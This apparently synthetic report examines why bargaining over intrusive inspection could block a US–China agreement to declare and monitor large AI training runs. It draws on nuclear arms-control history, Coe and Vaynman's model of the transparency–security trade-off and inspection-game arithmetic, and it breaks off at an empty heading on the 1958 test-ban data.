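# Verification and trust in US–China agreements: why bargaining over intrusive inspection can fail

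## What would have to be verified, and what inspection involves

In arms control, verification means judging whether another state is keeping an agreement. Two rival governments may fail to agree on how to verify a limit on a dangerous technology even when both prefer mutual restraint to an open race. Disputes over inspection have wrecked negotiations before, and they would probably come up early in any talks between the United States and China on limiting the training of AI systems.

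In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Remote monitoring alone therefore had a limited detection probability (the chance of revealing a violation that has occurred) and would also produce false alarms (signals of a violation when none has occurred). On-site inspections could settle doubtful cases but would also give foreign officials opportunities for espionage. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Seismologists had derived neither number, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on arms control and AI, treats both as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

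### The vocabulary of checking

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that state is keeping an agreement. In the early 1980s, for example, US monitoring detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States then made the verification judgment that the site violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required such radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. Moscow did not dispute that the radar existed, but said it was for space surveillance, which the treaty permitted. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, count the case as a success because the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation, though they doubt that the radar had much military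 significance.

The US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties created no neutral body to rule on such disputes. Each government reached its own verdict, and the two sides argued about it in a standing commission. They aimed to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, but did not expect to catch every violation. The American negotiator Paul Nitze described this standard to the Senate in 1988 as "high confidence, not perfect confidence". *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, describes the final judgment of compliance as essentially political, since leaders have to decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation.

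National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The standard example is a satellite that photographs missile silos. States use these systems without the other side's help, whether or not they have a treaty. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place inside a state, and it depends on that state's consent. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, American inspectors made 16 visits to Russian facilities in the first 11 months, and Russian inspectors made 17 visits to American ones.

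A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that a state demands at short notice because it suspects a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a member state can name a site in another member state, and the host may learn the location only 12 hours before the team reaches its border. The host has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to provide access within the site's perimeter.

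Managed access rules let the inspected state shield unrelated secrets while inspectors check compliance. The host of a chemical weapons inspection may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors may not look for unrelated information or keep any they come across.

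These rules suit a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but inspectors go to a data centre to examine the computers themselves. If the host logged the computers off to protect its secrets, it would also hide the evidence the inspectors need.

When a technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, the evidence inspectors need tends to be close to secrets. Daley's example is a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Similarly, a large cluster of AI chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, sometimes all in the same building.

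### The reference agreement

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, works through a deliberately demanding case, and this report uses a simplified version as its reference agreement. The United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a compute threshold and ban undeclared ones. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The compute threshold is the amount of computation above which the agreement applies.

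In Daley's fuller version, each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would receive those records in a narrowly specified form, check them against chip counts and other evidence, and request managed access if anything suggested a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

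This agreement lets either side train a model of any size, so long as it declares the run and accepts monitoring. Each side gets warning of what the other is doing. Daley regards that as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still a useful one, and he finds it most plausible when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead would last. If the leading country expects its lead to become permanent, it has little reason to sign, and no inspection scheme can give it one. The two-country frame is also a simplification, because a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

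Verifying the agreement requires finding the places that hold enough chips for a large training run and establishing what those chips have been computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. The methods that a state can use on its own, such as satellite imagery, energy monitoring and customs data, mostly help with finding the places. Establishing what the chips have computed is harder. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suspect that even a visit to the data centre would probably not reveal an unauthorised run unless the chips also kept some log of their activity.

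### Counting computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. This work is all arithmetic, and it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and a data centre houses the chips and supplies their power, cooling and network connections.

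Take 10,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days. ("Useful" matters here, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and fall well short of their advertised peak.) Together they do 4×10¹⁸ operations a second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the run comes to:

10,000 × (4×10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times the 10²⁵ FLOP that Wasil and colleagues give as the approximate scale of the most powerful systems of 2024.

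An inspector has to establish all three factors. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the cluster would cross it after about 29 days. An inspector who had counted every chip correctly but could not tell how long the chips spent on training could not distinguish a permitted run of 25 days from an undeclared run of 90. The operator could also divide the 90-day run among four sites with 2,500 chips each. Each site would then do about 7.8×10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold, so the agreement would cover the run only if its rules added the sites together.

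One reason to count computation, even though governments worry about what the finished model can do, is that capabilities are very hard to test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it favours strict international limits. Its *Summary* of verification mechanisms nonetheless concedes that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The most capable systems, however, tend to be those trained at the largest scale. Computation also leaves far more physical evidence than a new algorithm does. A large run needs chips from a concentrated supply chain, a great deal of electricity and close coordination among machines, all of which can be detected before the model is complete.

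Training compute is an imperfect proxy, though. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so inspectors would have to check an operator's claim that a cluster only answers customers' queries. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a training run below the threshold may eventually produce the kind of model that negotiators set the threshold to cover. Daley adds that some models gain new capabilities without further training, by computing for longer when they answer. He still defends verifying training compute in the near term, though the parties would have to revise what they monitor as the technology changes.

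### What "lack of trust" covers

The "lack of trust" often blamed for failed negotiations can refer to at least three doubts, and more inspection affects each one differently.

A government may doubt that its rival will comply. Under the reference agreement, Washington might suspect an undeclared run at a hidden Chinese cluster, and Beijing might suspect one inside a classified American programme. More inspection reduces this doubt, because better access makes violations more likely to be detected and gives a compliant state a way to show that it is complying.

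A state may doubt that inspectors will stick to their task. To find out whether an AI training run stayed below an agreed computing threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the layout of the connections between chips, utilisation figures and network traffic. The same information would reveal something about how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities support national-security work. More inspection therefore makes this fear worse. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that reveals whether a state complies may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

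According to the Congressional Research Service, when the Senate and outside commentators debated New START, some questioned whether the United States would learn enough to detect Russian cheating, while others questioned whether Russia would learn too much about American forces. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore hard to interpret, because a government that plans to cheat will turn them away, but so may one that intends to comply and has something else to protect.

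The remaining doubt is whether anybody will act on a violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. A 90 per cent chance of exposure is a weak deterrent if exposure brings only a diplomatic protest. More inspection does very little about this. With AI, the response would also have to come quickly, because a finished model is easy to copy. In the worked example, the run ends about 61 days after it crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. Exposure within that time could still lead to an interruption, but afterwards the other government learns only that it has fallen behind. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access, but whether Washington or Beijing would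 impose them on the other is a political question.

### How an agreement can fail

Bargaining over inspection can fail even when governments sign a treaty, because the treaty may cover less than they set out to ban. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. They reached a narrower agreement later that year by limiting it to tests that each could observe from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification, so those who had hoped for a comprehensive ban could consider it a failure.

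The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the number or size of large data centres, with no rule about what their chips compute. Each country could check much of the other's compliance using satellites and energy data, without inspectors entering any buildings. But such a limit would leave training runs unexamined and give both countries a reason to spread their chips over many smaller sites.

An agreement can also fail after it has begun to work. Inspectors visit for some years, and then the visits stop, perhaps over a disputed site or an unrelated quarrel. This may leave a state worse off than if it had never relied on inspections, particularly if it has let its own intelligence collection lapse. The other side also keeps whatever its inspectors learned. A government that foresees this has one more reason to offer little access at the start.

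### Why the question is live

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy from 29 July lists 1,171 names, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

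The letter mainly asks for the means to slow down, a more modest request than an agreement to do so, and the joint statement mentions neither China nor inspections. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* soon argued that any collective pacing would require a way for companies and countries to verify that all the others were complying. In September, Amodei (2026) put coordination with authoritarian governments last among the three steps proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He qualified that step with "to the extent this is possible" because compliance would be difficult to verify.

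As of late November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced any limit on AI training. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI risks. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a statement of principle about the use of AI and sets no rule for training. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

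## Formal models of the bargain over inspection

Governments spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. Rivals who arm against each other could often negotiate the same outcome and save the money, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that means to comply can let its rival inspect. They model what happens when it does.

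### The players and their moves

The model has two states, a monitor and an armer. Under the reference agreement, each country would play both roles, and "arming" would mean an undeclared training run above the compute threshold.

In each of an endless series of periods, the two states divide a set of disputed issues worth 1. Both care somewhat less about the future than the present, so they discount the next period's value by a factor δ, which is below 1. Each period, the monitor either offers a division of the issues or takes some costly action against the armer. If the monitor makes an offer, the armer chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. After accepting, the armer can secretly try to arm at a cost k, and it succeeds with probability λ.

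A successful attempt becomes known at once, because the armer wants to bargain with its new strength. The monitor may also detect a failed attempt. If the armer is closed, the monitor has only its own intelligence to rely on, and the probability of detection, τc, is fairly low. If the armer is open, for example by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or handing over reports, the probability rises to τo.

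The game ends in conflict if the monitor takes its costly action or the armer rejects an offer. Conflict here covers invasion, sanctions and an ordinary arms race, all of which are expensive ways for the monitor to protect its position. Each state expects some value from conflict, and the armer expects more once it has armed. The armer may expect less if it has been open to inspectors, because they can recruit sources, pick out targets or discover weaknesses in forces the agreement does not cover.

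### Why fear of cheating is not enough

Without a deal, the armer stays closed and tries to arm, and the monitor either tolerates this or responds with conflict. The armer stays closed to avoid doing worse in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix that closing does not hide the armer's attempt to arm, because the monitor already expects it.

In a deal, the armer refrains from arming and the monitor offers it a better division than it would otherwise get. If the monitor catches it cheating, both go back to life without a deal. The armer will comply only if

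δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − P)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the armer expects from conflict once it has armed, and P is what it expects after being caught. On the left, S is the surplus, the value that a deal saves for the two sides to share. The armer loses its reward if its attempt succeeds and becomes public (probability λ), or if it fails and the monitor detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

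For a deal without access, τ is the closed detection probability τc. The "transparency requirement" is Coe and Vaynman's term for the lowest detection probability that satisfies the inequality. It is higher when a state could arm more quickly or when arming would change the balance of power more. In their example, limiting a state that is proficient in nuclear technology to a hundred warheads requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power much less if the state were allowed a hundred.

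If the monitor's own intelligence falls short, the armer can raise the probability of detection by admitting inspectors. In principle, it could make detection certain by letting them go anywhere at any time without notice. If access had no other effect, the armer would willingly grant it, because the deal leaves it better off. Coe and Vaynman conclude that some level of access short of perfect would then always be enough. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why negotiations fail, since the armer could address that fear by granting enough access.

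### The promise a monitor cannot make

Inspections can reveal information that would help the monitoring state in a conflict. That state might then prefer exploiting the information to keeping the deal, and it cannot commit not to. The other state foresees this and refuses access, so the monitoring state cannot check whether its rival is arming.

An open deal has to satisfy the earlier inequality, with τo as the detection probability, and a second one as well:

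1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the monitor's expected payoff from conflict against a state that is open to its inspectors, and C is the armer's expected payoff if it has shut them out but has not yet managed to arm. The left-hand side is the total the two could get by leaving the deal, the monitor by exploiting what it has learned and the armer by shutting out inspectors and arming. The 1 is the current period, which they have already divided. The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the issues will keep both in the deal.

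A deal must give the monitor enough access to deter the armer, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit that access than keep to the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit the security requirement. When the transparency–security trade-off is severe, deterrence requires more access than the limit allows, so no amount of access will work.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let δ = 0.9, so lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. An attempt to arm reduces the armer's payoff by k = 0.1 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.3. While the armer is closed, conflict is worth 4.5 to the monitor and 3.5 to the armer. Once the armer has armed, conflict is worth 1 to the monitor and 8 to the armer. The monitor's own intelligence detects an attempt with probability 0.2.

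Without a deal, the armer could expect about 5.57 by trying to arm in every period, and the monitor will not accept less than the 4.5 it could get from conflict. These add up to 10.07, but a peaceful arms build-up leaves only 9.73 to share because the attempts to arm cost money. Conflict therefore follows, worth 4.5 to the monitor and 3.5 to the armer, and a deal would save a surplus of 10 − 8 = 2.

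In a deal without access, the temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.27 × (8 − 3.5) = 1.115. With a detection probability of 0.2, the expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) × 2 = 0.792, which is too small to deter the armer. Deterrence would take a detection probability of about 0.46.

Let access make up the difference, but let it also move some value d from the armer to the monitor in the event of conflict. The monitor's conflict value becomes 4.5 + d and the armer's 3.5 − d. The compliance condition is then

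0.54 + 1.26τ ≥ 1.115 + 0.27d

and the security condition works out as d ≤ 0.76. Access that is easier to exploit makes compliance harder to buy, because the monitor has to keep more for itself if it is to prefer the deal, and this leaves less with which to reward the armer.

| Value that access moves to the monitor (d) | Detection needed for compliance | Highest detection that is secure | Is there a deal? |
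|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | No ceiling | Yes |
| Equal to the rise in detection above 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Twice the rise in detection above 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | No |

Only the leakage has changed in the last row. Both states would still gain from a verified limit, and inspectors could still detect cheating with any desired reliability. The deal disappears when access transfers about 1.8 times as much value as it adds through detection. A modest improvement in protecting secrets could therefore restore the deal, but better detection would not.

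The claim that enough access always removes the fear of cheating depends on how quickly a state can arm. Coe and Vaynman assume periods so short that little arming can happen before the monitor reacts. If an attempt to arm instead has a 0.5 probability of succeeding in a single period, and the other numbers stay the same, the temptation to cheat (1.925) exceeds the expected loss (1.8) even when detection is certain and no secrets leak. The armer cheats openly because it has a good chance of finishing before the monitor can react. In the reference agreement, the equivalent would be a training run that ends before the other government has decided how to respond.

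### What makes the trade-off severe

Coe and Vaynman compare two bans that would each keep a state from building nuclear weapons. To verify a ban on producing fissile material, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To verify a ban on turning freely available fissile material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. The second ban requires more intrusive inspections for the same chance of detection, at sites that hold many other secrets. Inspections reveal less new information in a state where civilian firms own the relevant sites and the press already reports on military affairs.

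*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) turns these observations into two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on physical features, how the two versions are developed and deployed, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Low distinguishability means verification needs more monitoring. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitoring exposes more information unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. In the worked example's terms, low distinguishability raises how much detection access must provide, and high integration raises d.

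Vaynman and Volpe then apply the two variables to 24 weapons technologies. Long-range ballistic missiles are fairly easy to distinguish and have few uses, so the technology itself posed few obstacles to agreement. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology is confined to a few activities, and states have been able to accept intensive inspections of it. Ships have many military and commercial uses, but a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel. Agreement is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place drones, cyber weapons and recent space systems in it. Almost no technology in this zone has come under an arms control agreement.

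They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and describe the challenges for efforts to control it as insurmountable. This extrapolates from their cases, which are weapons and weapon platforms and exclude technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Their argument about AI also mainly concerns telling military systems from civilian ones, which would require examining their inner workings. The reference agreement does not require this, because it covers every run above the threshold, whoever the customer is. Inspectors would instead have to distinguish training from other computation and declared runs from undeclared ones, which is still hard but perhaps more tractable. However, the agreement does not reduce integration, since the same chips may still do both commercial and military work.

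States can get around low distinguishability by restricting military and civilian uses alike. Coe and Vaynman remark that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked compliance without inspectors. The economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on all large data centres would work the same way and have the same drawback. Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead that governments limit how states use a dead-zone technology, not whether they possess it. Governments could then respond only after the harm had occurred, which would be of little use if they fear a rival gaining a decisive lead.

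A third party could also inspect and report only whether the state had complied. This would remove the trade-off in principle, and the joint secretariat in Daley's version of the reference agreement is a partial attempt at it. But both governments would have to believe that the inspectors would report a violation and that the rival's intelligence service had not recruited any of them. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

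Coe and Vaynman examine the trade-off in Iraq, the conferences between the world wars and several Cold War negotiations, and calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of the rivalries in which a severe trade-off sometimes arose, not how much of that spending better inspection rules would have prevented. The model is also hard to test independently, because nobody can measure d directly. Coe and Vaynman infer the severity of the trade-off from what officials wrote and said at the time, but officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons have a strong incentive to cite the risk of spying.

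### Inspection games and the size of the penalty

Older models take the amount of inspection as given and show what will deter a violation. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these models to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. The same mathematics now applies to auditing, environmental regulation and ticket inspection, which is the simplest case. *Applications of Inspection Games* models a passenger who decides whether to pay the fare and a transport operator that decides how often to check, ignoring moral considerations. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60 (invented figures), paying is cheaper on average when the operator checks more than one ride in 20.

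For an arms agreement, let g be the gain from a violation that nobody detects and L the penalty that follows an alarm. Inspectors raise an alarm with probability p if the state has cheated. They raise a false alarm with probability f if it has complied. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that analysts include both kinds of error because inspectors never have the people, equipment or time for complete surveillance. Assume for now that a state caught cheating loses its gain as well as paying the penalty. Then it complies if

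(p − f)L ≥ (1 − p)g

With a detection probability of 0.5 and no false alarms, a penalty as large as the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If inspectors also raise false alarms with probability 0.2, the penalty has to be about 1.7 times the gain. False alarms weaken deterrence because compliant states are sometimes punished too, which reduces the advantage of complying. If an alarm is as likely after compliance as after cheating, no penalty can deter cheating.

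A violator can sometimes keep its gain even after it is caught. If an undeclared training run has finished and someone has copied the model, detection comes too late to take the model away. The condition then becomes (p − f)L ≥ g. With a detection probability of 0.9 and no false alarms, the penalty needed rises tenfold, from about 0.11 to 1.11 times the gain.

Timing matters in another way when a treaty fixes a quota of inspections, as the 1963 test ban proposals did. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a model by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods and the inspected state can count the visits. With one visit for two years, the state can cheat in the second year if the inspector always visits in the first, and in the first year if the inspector always waits. If a caught violation scores +1 for the inspector, a missed one −1 and full compliance 0,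 the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first year with probability one third.

An inspector who can publicly commit to such a random plan does better still. Michael Maschler showed that the inspected state will then behave legally as long as inspections remain. Once the year's last inspection is over, the quota no longer deters the state from violating the agreement.

### After detection

These games treat the penalty as a single parameter, L, but somebody has to impose it. The American strategist Fred Ikle raised this problem in a 1960 study and brought it to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, asking "after detection—what?" Ikle tried to answer the question, but Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that later writers have treated it as rhetorical, often to argue that arms control between enemies is a delusion.

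Ikle separated two kinds of military response. A restorative measure puts the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement, for instance by resuming the weapons programme it had given up. Ikle thought this a poor deterrent, because a cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inspection game, a purely restorative response means that L is zero, so the violator loses nothing if it is caught. Cheating is then worthwhile at any detection probability below 1, because the violator still gains if it escapes detection.

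A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. But it requires what Ikle called a double sacrifice, because the injured state must both pay for more defence and risk fiercer military competition. He doubted that governments would keep this up, because the injured state might have other policies it would rather not jeopardise and the world's public soon forgets violations. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, which arguably need deterring more.

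The punishment in Coe and Vaynman's model is often only restorative. When the armer remains closed to inspection, a violation returns both sides to where they would be without a deal. This still deters cheating because the armer would lose what it gains from the deal. In the worked example, a deal without access could be worth up to 5.5 to the armer, against 3.5 once it collapses. Ikle's pessimism about restorative measures is therefore most justified when the potential violator gains little from the agreement. The threat to end the deal may also lack credibility, because the monitor would lose its own share of the surplus and both governments might do better by repairing the agreement after a violation. Coe and Vaynman assume that this won't happen, but a potential cheater could reasonably bet on it.

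Ikle's question came up again in Clark (1983), *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, a White House memorandum whose subject line ends "So What?". It passed President Reagan a senator's article on the implications of Soviet non-compliance. Roberts adds that other governments may not believe the evidence, a difficulty that has grown since Ikle wrote. Allies who have come to distrust American claims about violations are harder to recruit for sanctions, though Roberts suspects some also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

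### Trust as a belief about motives

The models so far assume that each state knows what the other wants. In his 2005 book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd assumes that states are uncertain about this. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, from E-International Relations, reports that Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation, and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit it. Much of the literature instead assumes that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting the other side is always the better choice, according to *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of Kydd's book. That assumption leaves little uncertainty about what the other side wants. In Kydd's account, a state's partner may actually prefer mutual restraint, but the state cannot be sure.

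This makes trust a matter of degree. Suppose that restraint leaves a government 10 better off than racing if its rival reciprocates, and 30 worse off if its rival exploits it (these numbers are again invented). Restraint is worth the risk only if the government is at least 75 per cent confident that its rival will reciprocate. If inspection gives earlier warning and cuts the loss from 30 to 10, 50 per cent confidence is enough. Inspection lets the two governments cooperate with less trust, even though in this example it does not make the rival more trustworthy.

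Coe and Vaynman argue that with sufficient monitoring, trust is unnecessary and it does not matter whether either side secretly wants to overturn the status quo. They may be right about the armer's motives, but the armer still has to judge the monitor's motives. If it overestimates the danger of espionage, it will refuse access that would have been safe.

Wheeler (2008) raises a more basic objection, taken from the philosopher Martin Hollis. An actor that will always exploit others when it benefits from doing so is not trustworthy in the ordinary sense, even if it currently benefits from cooperating. On this view, trusting a rival means expecting it to forgo some advantages. This seems a fair point about the word "trust", but it may not matter much for an inspection agreement. Negotiators would presumably settle for a rival whose interests led it to comply, as long as those interests lasted.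 The objection matters more when interests shift, for instance because one country suddenly gains a lead.

### Where the assumptions strain

Coe and Vaynman rule out false alarms to keep the model simple. They say that a modest number would not change the results qualitatively, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the number grows, because a compliant state may be punished anyway. If monitoring produces a false alarm in 5 per cent of months and the deal ends with the first alarm, the chance that it collapses within a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent, even if nobody cheats. Real agreements would need to let the accused state explain itself before it is punished, but the delay would also give a cheater more time.

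The assumption that both sides know each other's payoffs is harder to defend. Coe and Vaynman's own account of Iraq contradicts it. They argue that American officials mostly failed to see how much inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security, and took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In the model, the monitor would know why the armer was refusing. With AI, governments are uncertain even about their own payoffs, because neither Washington nor Beijing can have much idea what an undeclared training run would be worth. They may therefore disagree on how much monitoring is enough before they consider how much is safe.

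States are not single actors either. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge an earlier literature, including work by Nancy Gallagher, that treats domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. They reply that the trade-off makes domestic politics so difficult, because governments refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This is probably part of the explanation. But it assumes that those who object to inspection are weighing the national interest. During the INF missile talks, Soviet leaders came to suspect that their own military objected mostly to protect itself from embarrassment. Under the reference agreement, some of the objectors would be companies. An AI laboratory could lose trade secrets to a foreign competitor, while much of the benefit of a verified limit would go to others.

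The two-sided version of the model, where each state can arm and each can inspect, is closer to the reference agreement. The main results still hold, but the conditions for a deal are more demanding because a single division of the issues must keep both states in the deal when each could cheat and each could spy on the other. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a sufficiently severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent any deal. Reciprocity alone therefore does not solve the problem. If China had more to hide at its facilities than the United States did, or the reverse, equal access could still be unacceptable to one of them.

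All of this assumes that both governments want a limit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that this precondition was missing for nuclear weapons. Leaders in the major powers did not think the lack of an agreement did them much harm, and no event like the Cuban missile crisis had changed their minds. They also had reason to hide any interest they had, because a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions in some other dispute. A government can then argue about inspection rules to hold out for better terms. From the outside, this would look much like the failure that Coe and Vaynman describe, but easing the trade-off would not end it.

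In the extreme case, a government expects to win the race and keep a lasting monopoly. Coe and Vaynman deny that this belief alone would prevent a deal. They argue that even a believer in nuclear superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, and that the weaker side could concede in negotiations what it would otherwise have lost. But this depends on what the weaker side can threaten. If the leader is the armer in the worked example and its rival's conflict value is lowered from 4.5 to 4, the rival would rather tolerate the arming than start a conflict. The surplus from a deal then falls from 2 to about 0.27, which is only what the leader expects to spend on its attempts to arm. With so little to share, the leader would cheat even if detection were certain and inspectors learned nothing else. Much shorter periods could make the deal workable, so the result again depends on how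 fast the rival can respond.

The two sides would also have to agree on what each concedes. A leading country that expects a permanent monopoly on a decisive technology would want concessions as large as if it had already won. A rival that thinks it is only a year behind would find this demand absurd. Even if they counted every chip in each other's data centres, they could still disagree about who was going to win.

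## The Baruch Plan and the nuclear test ban talks, 1946 to 1963

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and its inspectors would look for secret work in every country. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the committee argued that only an international agency could manage a technology with both civilian and military uses. Baruch added a provision that no state could veto the punishment of a violator.

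The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, would have to open its territory first and trust Washington to disarm later. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls afterwards. Moscow also objected that the authority would interfere in the Soviet economy, and that without a veto the Soviet Union would always be outvoted. A United Nations commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

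Discussion of a nuclear test ban began in the mid-1950s with the same dispute over sequence. The United States wanted a control system in place before testing stopped. The Soviet Union wanted testing to stop first, arguing that inspection without a treaty would only help American spies (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). It gave way in 1957 and agreed to control posts on its territory before a ban took effect. The two sides then argued over what such posts could detect.

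### What a seismograph could show

A nuclear test in the air or the sea spreads radioactive debris and sound waves that distant instruments can pick up. A deep underground test sends out only seismic waves, and so do earthquakes. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American shot of September 1957 and the first underground test to contain all its radioactive debris. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

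In 1958, experts accepted only one way of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. A clear downward reading therefore rules out an explosion. But this first movement is slight, and in a small event the background trembling of the ground can hide it. An operator could also reverse a reading by switching a few wires, so Western delegates would not rely on stations that the suspected country ran by itself.

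Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to design a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 posts. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts with about ten seismographs each, and the conference recommended a network based on his proposal. This network would identify about 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to examine the rest, which the Soviet delegates expected to number 20 a year and the Americans 100.

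The experts had data from only one contained nuclear explosion. Burr and Montford (2003) point out in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the experts' report was also ambiguous about who would work at the posts and how the control organisation would decide that an inspection was necessary. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event that remained unidentified. The Soviet Union wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

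### The new data

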